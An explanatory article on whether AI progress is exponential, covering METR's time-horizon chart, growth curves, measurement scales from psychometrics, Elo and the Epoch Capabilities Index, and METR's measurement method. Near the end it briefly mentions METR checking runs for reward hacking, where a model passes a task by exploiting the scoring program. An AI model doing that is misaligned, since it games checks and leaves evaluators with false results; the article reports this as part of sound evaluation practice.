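# Claims that AI grows exponentially and the record of predicted breakthroughs

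## What it means to say that AI grows exponentially

Saying that artificial intelligence (AI) grows exponentially means that some quantity associated with it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. The claim is well known today mostly because of a chart published in March 2025 with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. The chart plots the length of the software tasks that each model can finish about half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need, against the model's release date. METR calls this length the model's time horizon. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's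 Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that the newest models finish tasks that fill a person's working week.

The chart lent weight to a claim people have made since the 1950s, that machines are about to leap to human level or far past it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a word for runaway AI progress. Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) disputes this remark. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down. They expect an "intelligence explosion" to accompany it, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds still better AI.

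Steady doubling and a sudden leap can each happen without the other. Moore's law is the standard example of doubling without a leap. The number of components on a computer chip doubled at a regular pace for more than fifty years, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), and no single year stands out as the one in which computers jumped. If one invention raised a measure from 1 to 50, and the measure stayed flat before and after, that would be a leap without exponential growth.

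Forecasts also treat the two separately. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats new evidence on AI-assisted research as strong support for the view that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate support for the view that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, allow that progress may keep accelerating and for that reason doubt that it will bring a single step change. They think a series of large changes across science and technology may be a better description.

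### Five growth curves

In mathematics, "exponential" describes only the shape of a curve, though in everyday speech it means "very fast". Savings that earn 1% interest a year grow exponentially but take about 70 years to double.

In the formulas below, *x* is the quantity, *t* is time and *a* is the starting value. Linear growth adds the same amount *b* in every period, so x = a + bt. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so x = a · 2^(t/T), where *T* is the constant doubling time. Growth is superexponential when the doubling time keeps getting shorter. For example, x = a · 2^(t(t+1)/2) doubles in the first period, quadruples in the second and grows eightfold in the third. Hyperbolic growth, x = a / (1 − t/t\*), is superexponential growth that would reach infinity at a finite date *t\**. A logistic curve, x = K / (1 + (K/a − 1) · 2^(−t/T)), is S-shaped. It starts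 out like an exponential, passes an inflection point at half its ceiling *K*, and levels off.

The rows below all start at 1. The exponential doubles every period, and so does the logistic curve at first, before it levels off toward its ceiling of 1,000. The hyperbola reaches infinity at t = 6.

| Growth | Formula | t = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
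| Exponential | 2^t | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Superexponential | 2^(t(t+1)/2) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 3.6 × 10^16 |
| Hyperbolic | 6 / (6 − t) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | no value |
| Logistic | 1,000 / (1 + 999 · 2^(−t)) | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 31.0 | 506 |

In the table, the hyperbola only draws level with linear growth after five periods, but one period later it has no finite value. Its first doubling takes 3 periods, the next 1.5, the next 0.75, and this endless series adds up to exactly 6. Exponential growth has a speed proportional to *x*, while the speed of this hyperbola is proportional to *x* squared, so every gain also raises its percentage rate of growth. Genewein and colleagues explain that people expect something like this from AI because better AI speeds up research, and faster research yields better AI. They trace the idea to the computer scientist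 Ray Solomonoff in 1985. They add that in finite systems friction usually sets in long before the date when the curve would become infinite, and bends it into an S.

### Logarithmic axes

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal factors rather than equal amounts, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking the logarithm of the exponential formula gives log₂ x = log₂ a + t/T, a straight line with slope 1/T, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Linear growth bends below such a line, and superexponential growth bends above it.

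In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper behind METR's chart, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date. Its slope corresponds to one doubling every 207 days. A logarithmic axis also makes changes in the growth rate easier to see. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, uses one to identify two straight stretches in METR's data, the steeper of which starts in 2024.

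On a linear axis, exponential growth looks nearly flat and then steep, but the bend between the two is an effect of how the chart is drawn. Extending the chart by a few doublings moves the bend to the right and makes the old one look flat. Readers tend to mistake the bend for a moment when something happened.

A trend that has followed a straight line so far may still reach a ceiling later. At t = 5, the logistic curve in the table is 3% below the exponential. With a ceiling of 100,000 instead of 1,000, the gap would be 0.03%. Real measurements are far coarser than that. In January, one of the chart's main authors, writing for METR (2026), put the usual error on a model's time horizon at a factor of about two in each direction. The logistic curve in the table does not fall a factor of two behind the exponential until t = 10, when it is already halfway to its ceiling. Many readings together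 can reveal a bend sooner than one can, but before the bend begins they provide very little information about where a ceiling lies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to the chart, since with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings.

### The arithmetic of doubling times

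A quantity that doubles every *T* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. With a doubling time of seven months, that factor is 2^1.71, or about 3.3. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it is 2^3.33, or about 10. Over three years, the quantity doubles slightly more than five times at the slower rate, growing by a factor of about 35, and exactly ten times at the faster rate, growing by a factor of 1,024.

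A quantity that grows by a factor of *g* each year doubles every T = 12 / log₂(*g*) months. For example, it doubles every six months if it grows fourfold a year, and about every twenty months if it grows by half each year.

Because the doubling time sits in an exponent, modest changes in how analysts estimate it have large effects. In its January 2026 revision of the chart, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days counting only from 2023, and 89 days counting only from 2024. As yearly factors these are about 3.6, 7 and 17. (METR rounds the 196 days up to seven months, which is why the usual figure is 3.3 and not 3.6.)

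Growth is superexponential in the strict sense only if its doubling time keeps falling. If the doubling time falls from seven months to about four and then stays there, the result is two periods of exponential growth, the second faster than the first.

### Models, compute and scores that stop at 100%

The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, which are programs that produce text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They acquire their abilities through training. Developers have a model predict enormous amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, when it predicts badly. Later rounds of training reward it for solving problems. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to score models, usually by the percentage they get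 right.

A benchmark score reported as a percentage cannot grow exponentially for long. A score of 60% cannot double, because the maximum is 100%. This cap distorts the whole curve, not just the top. Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical task double every period, starting at 1 to 64. The score then runs 1.5%, 3%, 6%, 11%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80%, 89%, 94%. The odds grow exponentially throughout, but the score follows a logistic curve. One doubling adds 17 points in the middle and 5 near the top. Someone who looked only at the score would report a surge followed by a slowdown, even though the odds doubled every period. So a benchmark that levels off near 100% is poor evidence that AI has stalled, and a steep climb through the middle is poor evidence that it has taken off.

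Kwa and colleagues gave the quick exhaustion of benchmarks as one reason for measuring task length, since hours have no upper limit. The tests used to measure task length are still limited by the tasks they contain. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its collection had too few longer tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how imprecise this made the estimates. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November 2026 update added much longer tasks to extend the range the tests could measure.

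### Four claims in one sentence

"AI is growing exponentially" can refer to inputs, a single measured capability, model quality, or effects in the world. People switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph, but evidence for one is not by itself evidence for another.

The inputs to AI are money and computing power, which are measured in dollars and arithmetic operations and have a long record of exponential growth. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, spending on AI hardware about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade, and the compute used in the largest training runs about fourfold a year. Each year, developers have also needed only about a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same performance. Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in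 "effective compute". The factor of three is less certain than the others because researchers infer it from benchmark results and cannot count it directly.

A single measured capability is performance on one defined kind of task, expressed as a number. The best-known example is the time horizon, which has lately grown about as fast as effective compute, tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* calls this match a little suspicious but more likely a coincidence. The time horizon describes only the kind of task used to measure it, mainly software engineering. METR reports that the same method gives similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. The November update tried tasks that require judgment, such as designing new tests for AI models. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom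 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Model quality means how capable a model is across everything someone might ask of it. It does not necessarily grow exponentially when inputs do. If each further step in ability requires ten times as much compute as the last, and compute grows tenfold each year, quality rises by one step a year, which is linear growth. If ability rises in proportion to compute, quality grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues leave open both possibilities and everything in between.

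Claims that AI progress has sped up add to the confusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that since October 2025 the AI company Anthropic has gained about twice as fast as before on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that the research institute Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times. This is a large change if it holds, but a single doubling of speed does not make growth exponential. After a car speeds up from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour, its distance from home still grows linearly.

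AI's effects in the world are the jobs it does, the research it speeds up and the money it earns. A METR author warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the share of work that AI automates. A better model may need human help half as often, but its failures tend to be more complicated and take longer to fix. Some work is also worth handing over only to a model that succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a time horizon measured at a 50% success rate is little guide to whether a model is that reliable.

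Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on real work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. This slower growth is more damaging to the claim of exponential growth than the gap, which alone would not refute it, because a quantity can start much lower and still double on schedule.

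## Whether intelligence has a unit

A two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task, so it makes sense to ask whether time horizons grow exponentially. But the claim that AI became twice as intelligent this year assumes a scale on which "twice" means something, and psychologists have argued since the 1930s about whether their tests provide one. AI researchers borrowed many of the psychologists' methods and inherited this dispute.

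### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone can measure a sensation, such as how loud a tone seems. After seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" means. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which he distinguished by the mathematical changes one can make to the numbers while keeping the scale valid.

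An ordinal scale records only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. Any renumbering that keeps the order works equally well, so minerals numbered 1, 2 and 3 could just as well be numbered 1, 10 and 11.

An interval scale also has equal steps. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. One may multiply all the numbers by a constant and add another constant (x′ = ax + b), which is how one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Ratios are not meaningful, because the zero is a convention. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, since in Fahrenheit the same two days are 68 and 50 degrees.

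A ratio scale has a true zero, and only multiplication by a constant (x′ = ax) preserves its ratios, as when inches are converted to centimetres. Temperature also has a ratio scale, the kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero. The two days are at 293 and 283 kelvins, so the warmer one is about 3.5% hotter.

Different claims about AI progress need different kinds of scale. "This year's model is better than last year's" needs only an ordinal scale. "AI improved more this year than last year" compares two gains, so it needs an interval scale. "AI doubled" needs a ratio scale, and so does a logarithmic axis, which Stevens allowed only for quantities with a true zero. An interval scale can still show one kind of exponential growth, in which the yearly gains double, because the ratio between two gains doesn't depend on the unit or the zero point. For example, gains of 1, 2 and 4 degrees Celsius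 keep the same proportions in Fahrenheit.

Stevens thought that intelligence tests give ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his classification of scales to choose statistical methods. But anyone who claims that something doubled still has to say where zero is, even if they ignore the classification when choosing a method.

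### Michell's objection

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, questions the assumption that mental abilities are quantities at all. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), he distinguished showing that an attribute is a quantity from building a procedure to estimate how much of it someone has. He argued that psychologists had built the procedures without first showing that the attributes were quantities, and had adopted a definition of measurement that drew attention away from this omission. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), he called psychometrics, the science of mental testing, "pathological", arguing that its practitioners accept a basic hypothesis without seriously testing it and then ignore that they have done so.

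A quantity must have more than an order. If one person solves all the problems that another solves, and some harder ones too, the first person is better at such problems. For ability to be a quantity, the difference between them must also be a definite amount of ability, just as the difference between a 20 cm rod and a 30 cm rod is 10 cm of length. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, points out that psychological theories describe nothing of this sort. Nobody can say what feature of a question, or of the thinking that solves it, would make it require exactly twice the ability that another question does.

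The fullest answer came from defenders of item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the record of who got what right. The models assume that the chance of a correct answer rises along a particular curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) argue that researchers constantly check these models against data and often reject them. They concede that these checks can test the assumption that ability is a quantity only together with several others, such as that only one ability is at work and that the curve has the right shape. They argue that this is normal and that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation.

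Michell (2004) replied in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that his critics had misread the philosophy of science they relied on, and that his charge was against psychometricians, not their models. He later added that test-makers usually throw out questions that fit the model badly. With enough effort they can build a test to fit any model, so a good fit is weak evidence that the ability being tested has a unit.

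He also noticed that the equal steps depend on error in the test results. If testers removed every source of error, each person would solve all questions up to some difficulty and none beyond it. The results would then only rank people, because the models estimate the distances between people from the inconsistency that error produces. A better test would therefore give a coarser measurement, whereas in most sciences a better instrument gives a finer one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay that applies these debates to AI, suggests that this inconsistency may be part of what ability is, since a probability of success carries more information than a pass or fail. That would solve the problem only if the variation comes from ability and not from noise.

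Conjoint measurement, a branch of mathematics described by the statistician Shalizi, offers sharper tests. It deals with things that can only be measured together, such as test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty. One of its conditions is easy to apply to AI. Suppose that ability and difficulty are quantities and that a score depends only on the gap between them. If model A does at least as well on benchmark 2 as model B does on benchmark 1, and B does at least as well on benchmark 3 as model C does on benchmark 2, then A must do at least as well on benchmark 3 as C does on benchmark 1. Being able to rank models and benchmarks does not guarantee this, so repeated failures would count against a common unit. However, the condition assumes that scores rise equally steeply on every test. Borsboom and Mellenbergh point out that a real quantity could fail it where the steepness varies, and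 the steepness varies a great deal among AI benchmarks.

### IQ

To calculate IQs from a classical intelligence test, testers count each person's correct answers, rank everyone, and spread the ranks over a bell curve. They set the average at 100 and one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15 points. Someone with an IQ of 115 scores above 84% of people, someone with 130 above about 98%, and someone with 150 above all but roughly one person in 2,300.

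An IQ of 150 does not mean 50% more intelligence than an IQ of 100. Lewis notes that the average of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions. If testers had set the average at 0 and the standard deviation at 1, the same two people would score 3.3 and 0, and the ratio between their scores would be infinite.

The spacing of IQ scores is also a convention. The gap from 100 to 115 equals the gap from 130 to 145 because test designers chose to fit scores to a bell curve. If they had chosen a curve with a longer right-hand tail, the same ranking would give a bigger gap at the top. IQ also couldn't show exponential growth in a whole population, because testers reset the average to 100 when they update their norms.

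IQ is still useful for its main purposes. It predicts school and job performance fairly well, and averages and correlations remain informative even if the scale is moderately stretched.

### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, and some AI leaderboards use the same system, treating each human vote between two models' answers as a game. If A and B have ratings S_A and S_B, the probability that A wins (counting a draw as half a win) is

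P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points gives a player a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are rated near 200 or near 3,000. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. Elo has no true zero, so a rating of 2,800 does not mean a player is twice as skilled as one rated 1,400.

The Bradley–Terry model, from which Elo derives, does have one. It gives each player a strength, *a* or *b*, and sets

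P(A wins) = a / (a + b).

The odds that A wins are then a to b. A player of strength zero never wins, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of winning against every opponent. The two formulas are equivalent, with a = 10^(S_A/400), so doubling a player's strength always adds 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120, Elo points.

A player who gains 120 Elo points a year is improving linearly on the Elo scale and exponentially on the Bradley–Terry scale. Both descriptions are correct and come from the same games. "Doubled" is meaningful only on the Bradley–Terry scale, where it means that the player's odds of winning have doubled.

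The odds of winning are close to what people mean by being good at chess, but this isn't true of most other abilities. Lewis imagines two workers, Alice and Bob, with Alice 10% more productive. An employer who can spot a 1% difference in productivity will almost always hire Alice, so her "rating" will be far above Bob's. An employer who can spot only a 50% difference will hire them about equally often, so their ratings will be close. The gap in ratings depends on what the employer can detect, even when the workers' productivity stays the same. Similarly, a coding model that beats another 999 times in 1,000 may be only slightly better, if the tests reliably detect slight differences.

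Anyone can apply the method to a math exam by treating each question as an opponent. A student who gets 6 out of 10 has odds of 3 to 2 against the questions, and a student who gets 4 out of 10 has odds of 2 to 3. The stronger student is 2.25 times as good by odds and 1.5 times by marks. Marks and odds are both ratio scales, but it would be silly to read either number as the ratio of their mathematical ability.

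### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies item response theory to AI, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method, fitting it to 1,324 scores that 179 models had earned on 38 benchmarks. Its equation is

score = σ(α(C − D)).

*C* is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the ECI, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. α is the slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes that point. In examples from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, but about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. σ is the logistic function,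 σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the benchmark scores, which are the only data. The search relies on different models having taken overlapping sets of benchmarks. The best fit is never unique, because adding the same amount to every C and every D changes no prediction, and neither does halving every slope α while doubling every C and D. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original paper, GPT-5 was at 2.65. This property is well known in psychometrics, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an ability scale of this kind has no intrinsic origin or unit.

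So the ECI is not a ratio scale. Whether it is an interval scale depends on σ. For example, successive models might score 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1. The table shows the capabilities these scores imply, first using σ and then using a straight line with the same steepness in the middle.

| Score | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, if scores follow σ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
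| Capability, if scores follow a straight line | −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Progress is perfectly steady with σ but slows to less than a third of its earlier pace with the straight line. Both shapes fit Ho and colleagues' real data about equally well. σ accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores, and the line, cut off at 0 and 100%, accounted for 86.8%. The choice matters less in the full index than in this example, because a model near the top of one benchmark is usually in the middle of another. Lewis calls the choice's effect on the broad picture relatively minor.

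A bigger change leaves the fit exactly as it was. Replace each capability C by c = e^C and each difficulty D by d = e^D. The same equation then reads

score = c^α / (c^α + d^α),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a slope added. Every predicted score stays the same to the last decimal. But a model that gains a fixed amount of C each year now multiplies its *c* by a fixed factor each year, so linear growth has turned into exponential growth. Michell rewrote the simplest item response model in the same way. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) recalls the general result, which the psychometrician Frederic Lord stated in 1975: stretch the ability scale in any way that keeps the order, and the result is an equally valid model. However well the equation fits, the fit cannot settle whether capability grows linearly or exponentially.

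### Prediction error

Some measures of AI, such as how well a language model predicts the next piece of text, need no assumptions about a hidden ability. If a model assigned probability *p* to the piece that actually came next, its error in bits is −log₂ p. The error is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for a half, 2 bits for a quarter and 4 bits for a sixteenth. The average error over a long text is on a ratio scale, because zero means perfect prediction and 4 bits is twice as much error as 2 bits.

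A scale in bits per word still measures prediction error. Halving the error from 4 bits to 2 raises the typical probability of the right word from a sixteenth to a quarter, but this does not mean the model is twice as intelligent. The error cannot fall to zero, since nobody could predict every word that another person writes. Lewis compares it with psychologists' measurements of people, such as reaction time, vocabulary and the number of digits someone can repeat from memory. All of these correlate weakly with intelligence. Yet trained memory athletes can repeat hundreds of digits, while most people can repeat about seven, without being dozens of times as intelligent.

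Efficiency has the same limitation. A model that matches an older one with a tenth of the compute is ten times as efficient, but not necessarily ten times as capable when it uses as much compute as the older one.

### Three models and one ranking

Suppose a company releases three models, A, B and C, a year apart. Everyone agrees that B is better than A and C is better than B. Three institutes publish scores for them.

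| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First institute | 130 | 140 | 150 | steady |
| Second institute | 1 | 2 | 4 | exponential |
| Third institute | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | slowing down |

All three institutes rank the models in the same order, and simple formulas convert one institute's scores into another's. If *x* is the first institute's score, the second's is 2^((x − 130)/10) and the third's is 2 − 2^(−(x − 130)/10). Testing more models would not help us choose between the institutes, because the formulas would convert those scores too. We would need some further fact showing whether the step from A to B is as big as the step from B to C, half as big, or twice as big.

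The same progress can look linear on one measure and exponential on another. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. Three models scoring 130, 140 and 150 would then have time horizons in the ratio 1 to 4 to 16. Analysts switch between linear and exponential scales as it suits them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took the logarithm of time horizons before fitting trends, to make progress roughly linear.

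### Lewis's argument that there is no good vertical axis

Gregory Lewis begins his essay with two charts. The chart of the ECI rises in a straight line, which suggests steady improvement, while the chart of time horizons curves upwards. He argues that they are essentially the same chart with different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures AI capability.

He argues that every such chart depends on two steps. The first goes from a measurement, such as a test score, to the thing the test measures, such as skill at answering maths questions. The second goes from there to what people care about, such as being good at maths. Even if both steps are loose, the chart can still support a ranking, because whoever scores higher is probably better. It can show how much better only if both steps follow something close to a law. A runner's time over 100 metres meets that condition, since it is almost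 the same thing as how fast the runner is. Football ability doesn't meet it, because although sprinting speed has a good unit and helps a footballer, nobody can say what a player twice as good as Zinedine Zidane would look like.

Capability indexes are also hard to interpret because people design benchmarks to tell current models apart. If progress slowed and designers responded by packing their questions into ever narrower bands of difficulty, small improvements would produce large jumps in score, and progress might look steady. Item response theory can separate progress from these changes in benchmark design, but only by assuming that scores follow a curve of the same shape on every benchmark, apart from shifting and stretching. Lewis doubts this assumption, without which the method yields only a ranking. He extends the objection to time horizons and to the apparent acceleration of 2024.

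School testing has the same problem. To follow children over many years, testers have to combine tests for different ages, much as the ECI combines benchmarks. Depending on the method used, children's progress seems either to speed up or to stall as they get older, and there is little evidence to show which is right. These testers have hundreds of questions and thousands of children to work with, while the ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models have been tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

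Lewis's argument counts just as much against people who say that AI is hitting a wall, since they also need progress to be measured in equal steps. So even if he is right, it doesn't follow that AI progress is slow. His argument also doesn't apply to exponential growth in things that have units, such as revenue or computing power.

### Epoch's case for a linear index

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, although other things that matter may not rise in proportion. It also treats a change in the trend's slope as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down.

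Some evidence supports this. Ho and colleagues fitted their model without data on release dates or compute, and the capability of the best models still rose along a roughly straight line, by 0.55 of the paper's units a year. When they dropped benchmarks at random and repeated the fit a hundred times, the median rate was 0.54. Within families of models trained by the same recipe, capability rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. An arbitrary scale would be unlikely to produce such simple patterns.

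Simplicity does not single out one scale for the index. If the index C equals k log F + b, where F is training compute, then e^C is proportional to F^k. This power law is about as simple as the logarithmic one, but steady growth in C is exponential growth in e^C. The regularities are good evidence that the index tracks something real, but much weaker evidence about which scale measures it in equal units.

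Appealing to what people find impressive can also count against the index. In a version that reached back to older models, Ho and colleagues found a gain of about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but many people had the impression that the first jump was larger. They suggest that the notable models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second jump feel smaller, and that data on the older models are sparse. Lewis has a simpler explanation, that the sizes of the jumps come from the modelling assumptions, so there was never a reason to expect them to match anyone's impressions.

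### Definitions that produce a number

Another way to get a unit is to define intelligence mathematically. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula for the intelligence of any agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. On this definition, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it does well across many environments.

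The result has a true zero, so one agent can score twice as high as another. But the weights add up to no more than 1, so Υ can never exceed 1, and an agent that scores 0.6 cannot double its score. Intelligence in this sense therefore cannot grow exponentially for long. In practice, no procedure can compute K for every environment, and K depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change the agents' scores and even their ranking.

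In 2019 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created ARC-AGI, proposed a different definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Roughly, a system would be twice as intelligent as another if it reached the same skill on equally unfamiliar tasks from half as much built-in knowledge and experience. By this definition, a model that improves only because it has trained on more text gains skill without gaining intelligence. Chollet's exact formula also relies on shortest programs that nobody can compute. In practice researchers use ARC-AGI scores, which are percentages and so are again capped at 100%.

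"Twice as intelligent" means something different under each of the two definitions, and a system could double on one while barely changing on the other. Anyone who says that intelligence is growing exponentially would still have to explain why one of the definitions is right, and then find a way to estimate intelligence under it.

### Scales that are useful without being true

Many researchers settle for less than a true unit. Stevens gave a "pragmatic sanction" to averaging ordinal scores because the results are often fruitful, though he advised caution about the conclusions. Michell quotes the psychometrician Susan Embretson, who accepts that mental abilities have "no natural metric" but defends item response models because equal steps on their scales correspond to equal steps in the logarithm of the odds of solving a question. Michell replies that usefulness is no evidence that ability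 is a quantity. He is right, but people who only want to predict test results don't need that evidence.

Both sides use temperature as an example. Early thermometers gave different readings because mercury and alcohol expand differently, and physicists took a long time to develop a theory with a temperature scale independent of any liquid. Lewis thinks AI might one day have a similar theory, but he doubts that it is close, because AI has few fixed points like freezing and boiling for checking a scale. A commenter on Lewis's essay objected that even the kelvin is partly a choice. Engineers who cool quantum computers find one degree near absolute zero far harder to remove than one degree at room temperature, and a logarithmic scale would work better for some purposes. Physicists settled on one scale because it works well with their other laws.

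Some useful scales are better than others. Lewis observes that people can compare the sizes of some gaps between things, as well as rank them. Most would agree, for example, that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than the United States and Iceland do. Such judgements rule out absurd scales, but they are far too rough to distinguish a growth rate of 30% from one of 60%.

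Ho and colleagues suggest using familiar models as a yardstick, so that a future model might be described as two "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" better than today's best. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* treats measures that directly estimate real-world quantities as more trustworthy, and recommends tracking particular milestones instead of one overall number. It also proposes showing how much models have improved by placing samples of their work side by side.

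## A single capability that doubles: the length of tasks AI can finish

A time horizon is measured in hours, which have a fixed unit and a true zero, so it can double in a sense that an IQ or an ECI score cannot. That makes METR's chart the best case for exponential growth in a single measured capability, and forecasters rely heavily on it. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which is more critical of the chart.

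A time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on which tasks METR chose, how it timed people on them and what curve it fitted to the results.

### How METR measures a time horizon

For most of 2026 METR used a set of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The quickest involve little more than looking up a fact, and the longest would take a person more than a working day. Tasks such as writing a function or training a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) fall in between. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result.

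METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals to do it as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's data and put the usual number of attempts at about four per task in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR sets aside the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours average out at two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

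Each model then attempts every task six times, using software that lets it run commands and work through many steps. METR checks the runs for reward hacking, in which a model passes by exploiting the scoring program without doing the work. The time a model takes doesn't affect its result. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

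P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

*P* is the predicted chance that the model succeeds at a task, *t* is the time a human needs for the task, and *h* is the model's time horizon. σ is the same logistic function as in the ECI equation. When *t* equals *h*, the term in brackets is zero and the predicted chance is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

If a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, an eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is σ(−1.2), or about 23%.

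| Human time for the task | 15 min | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

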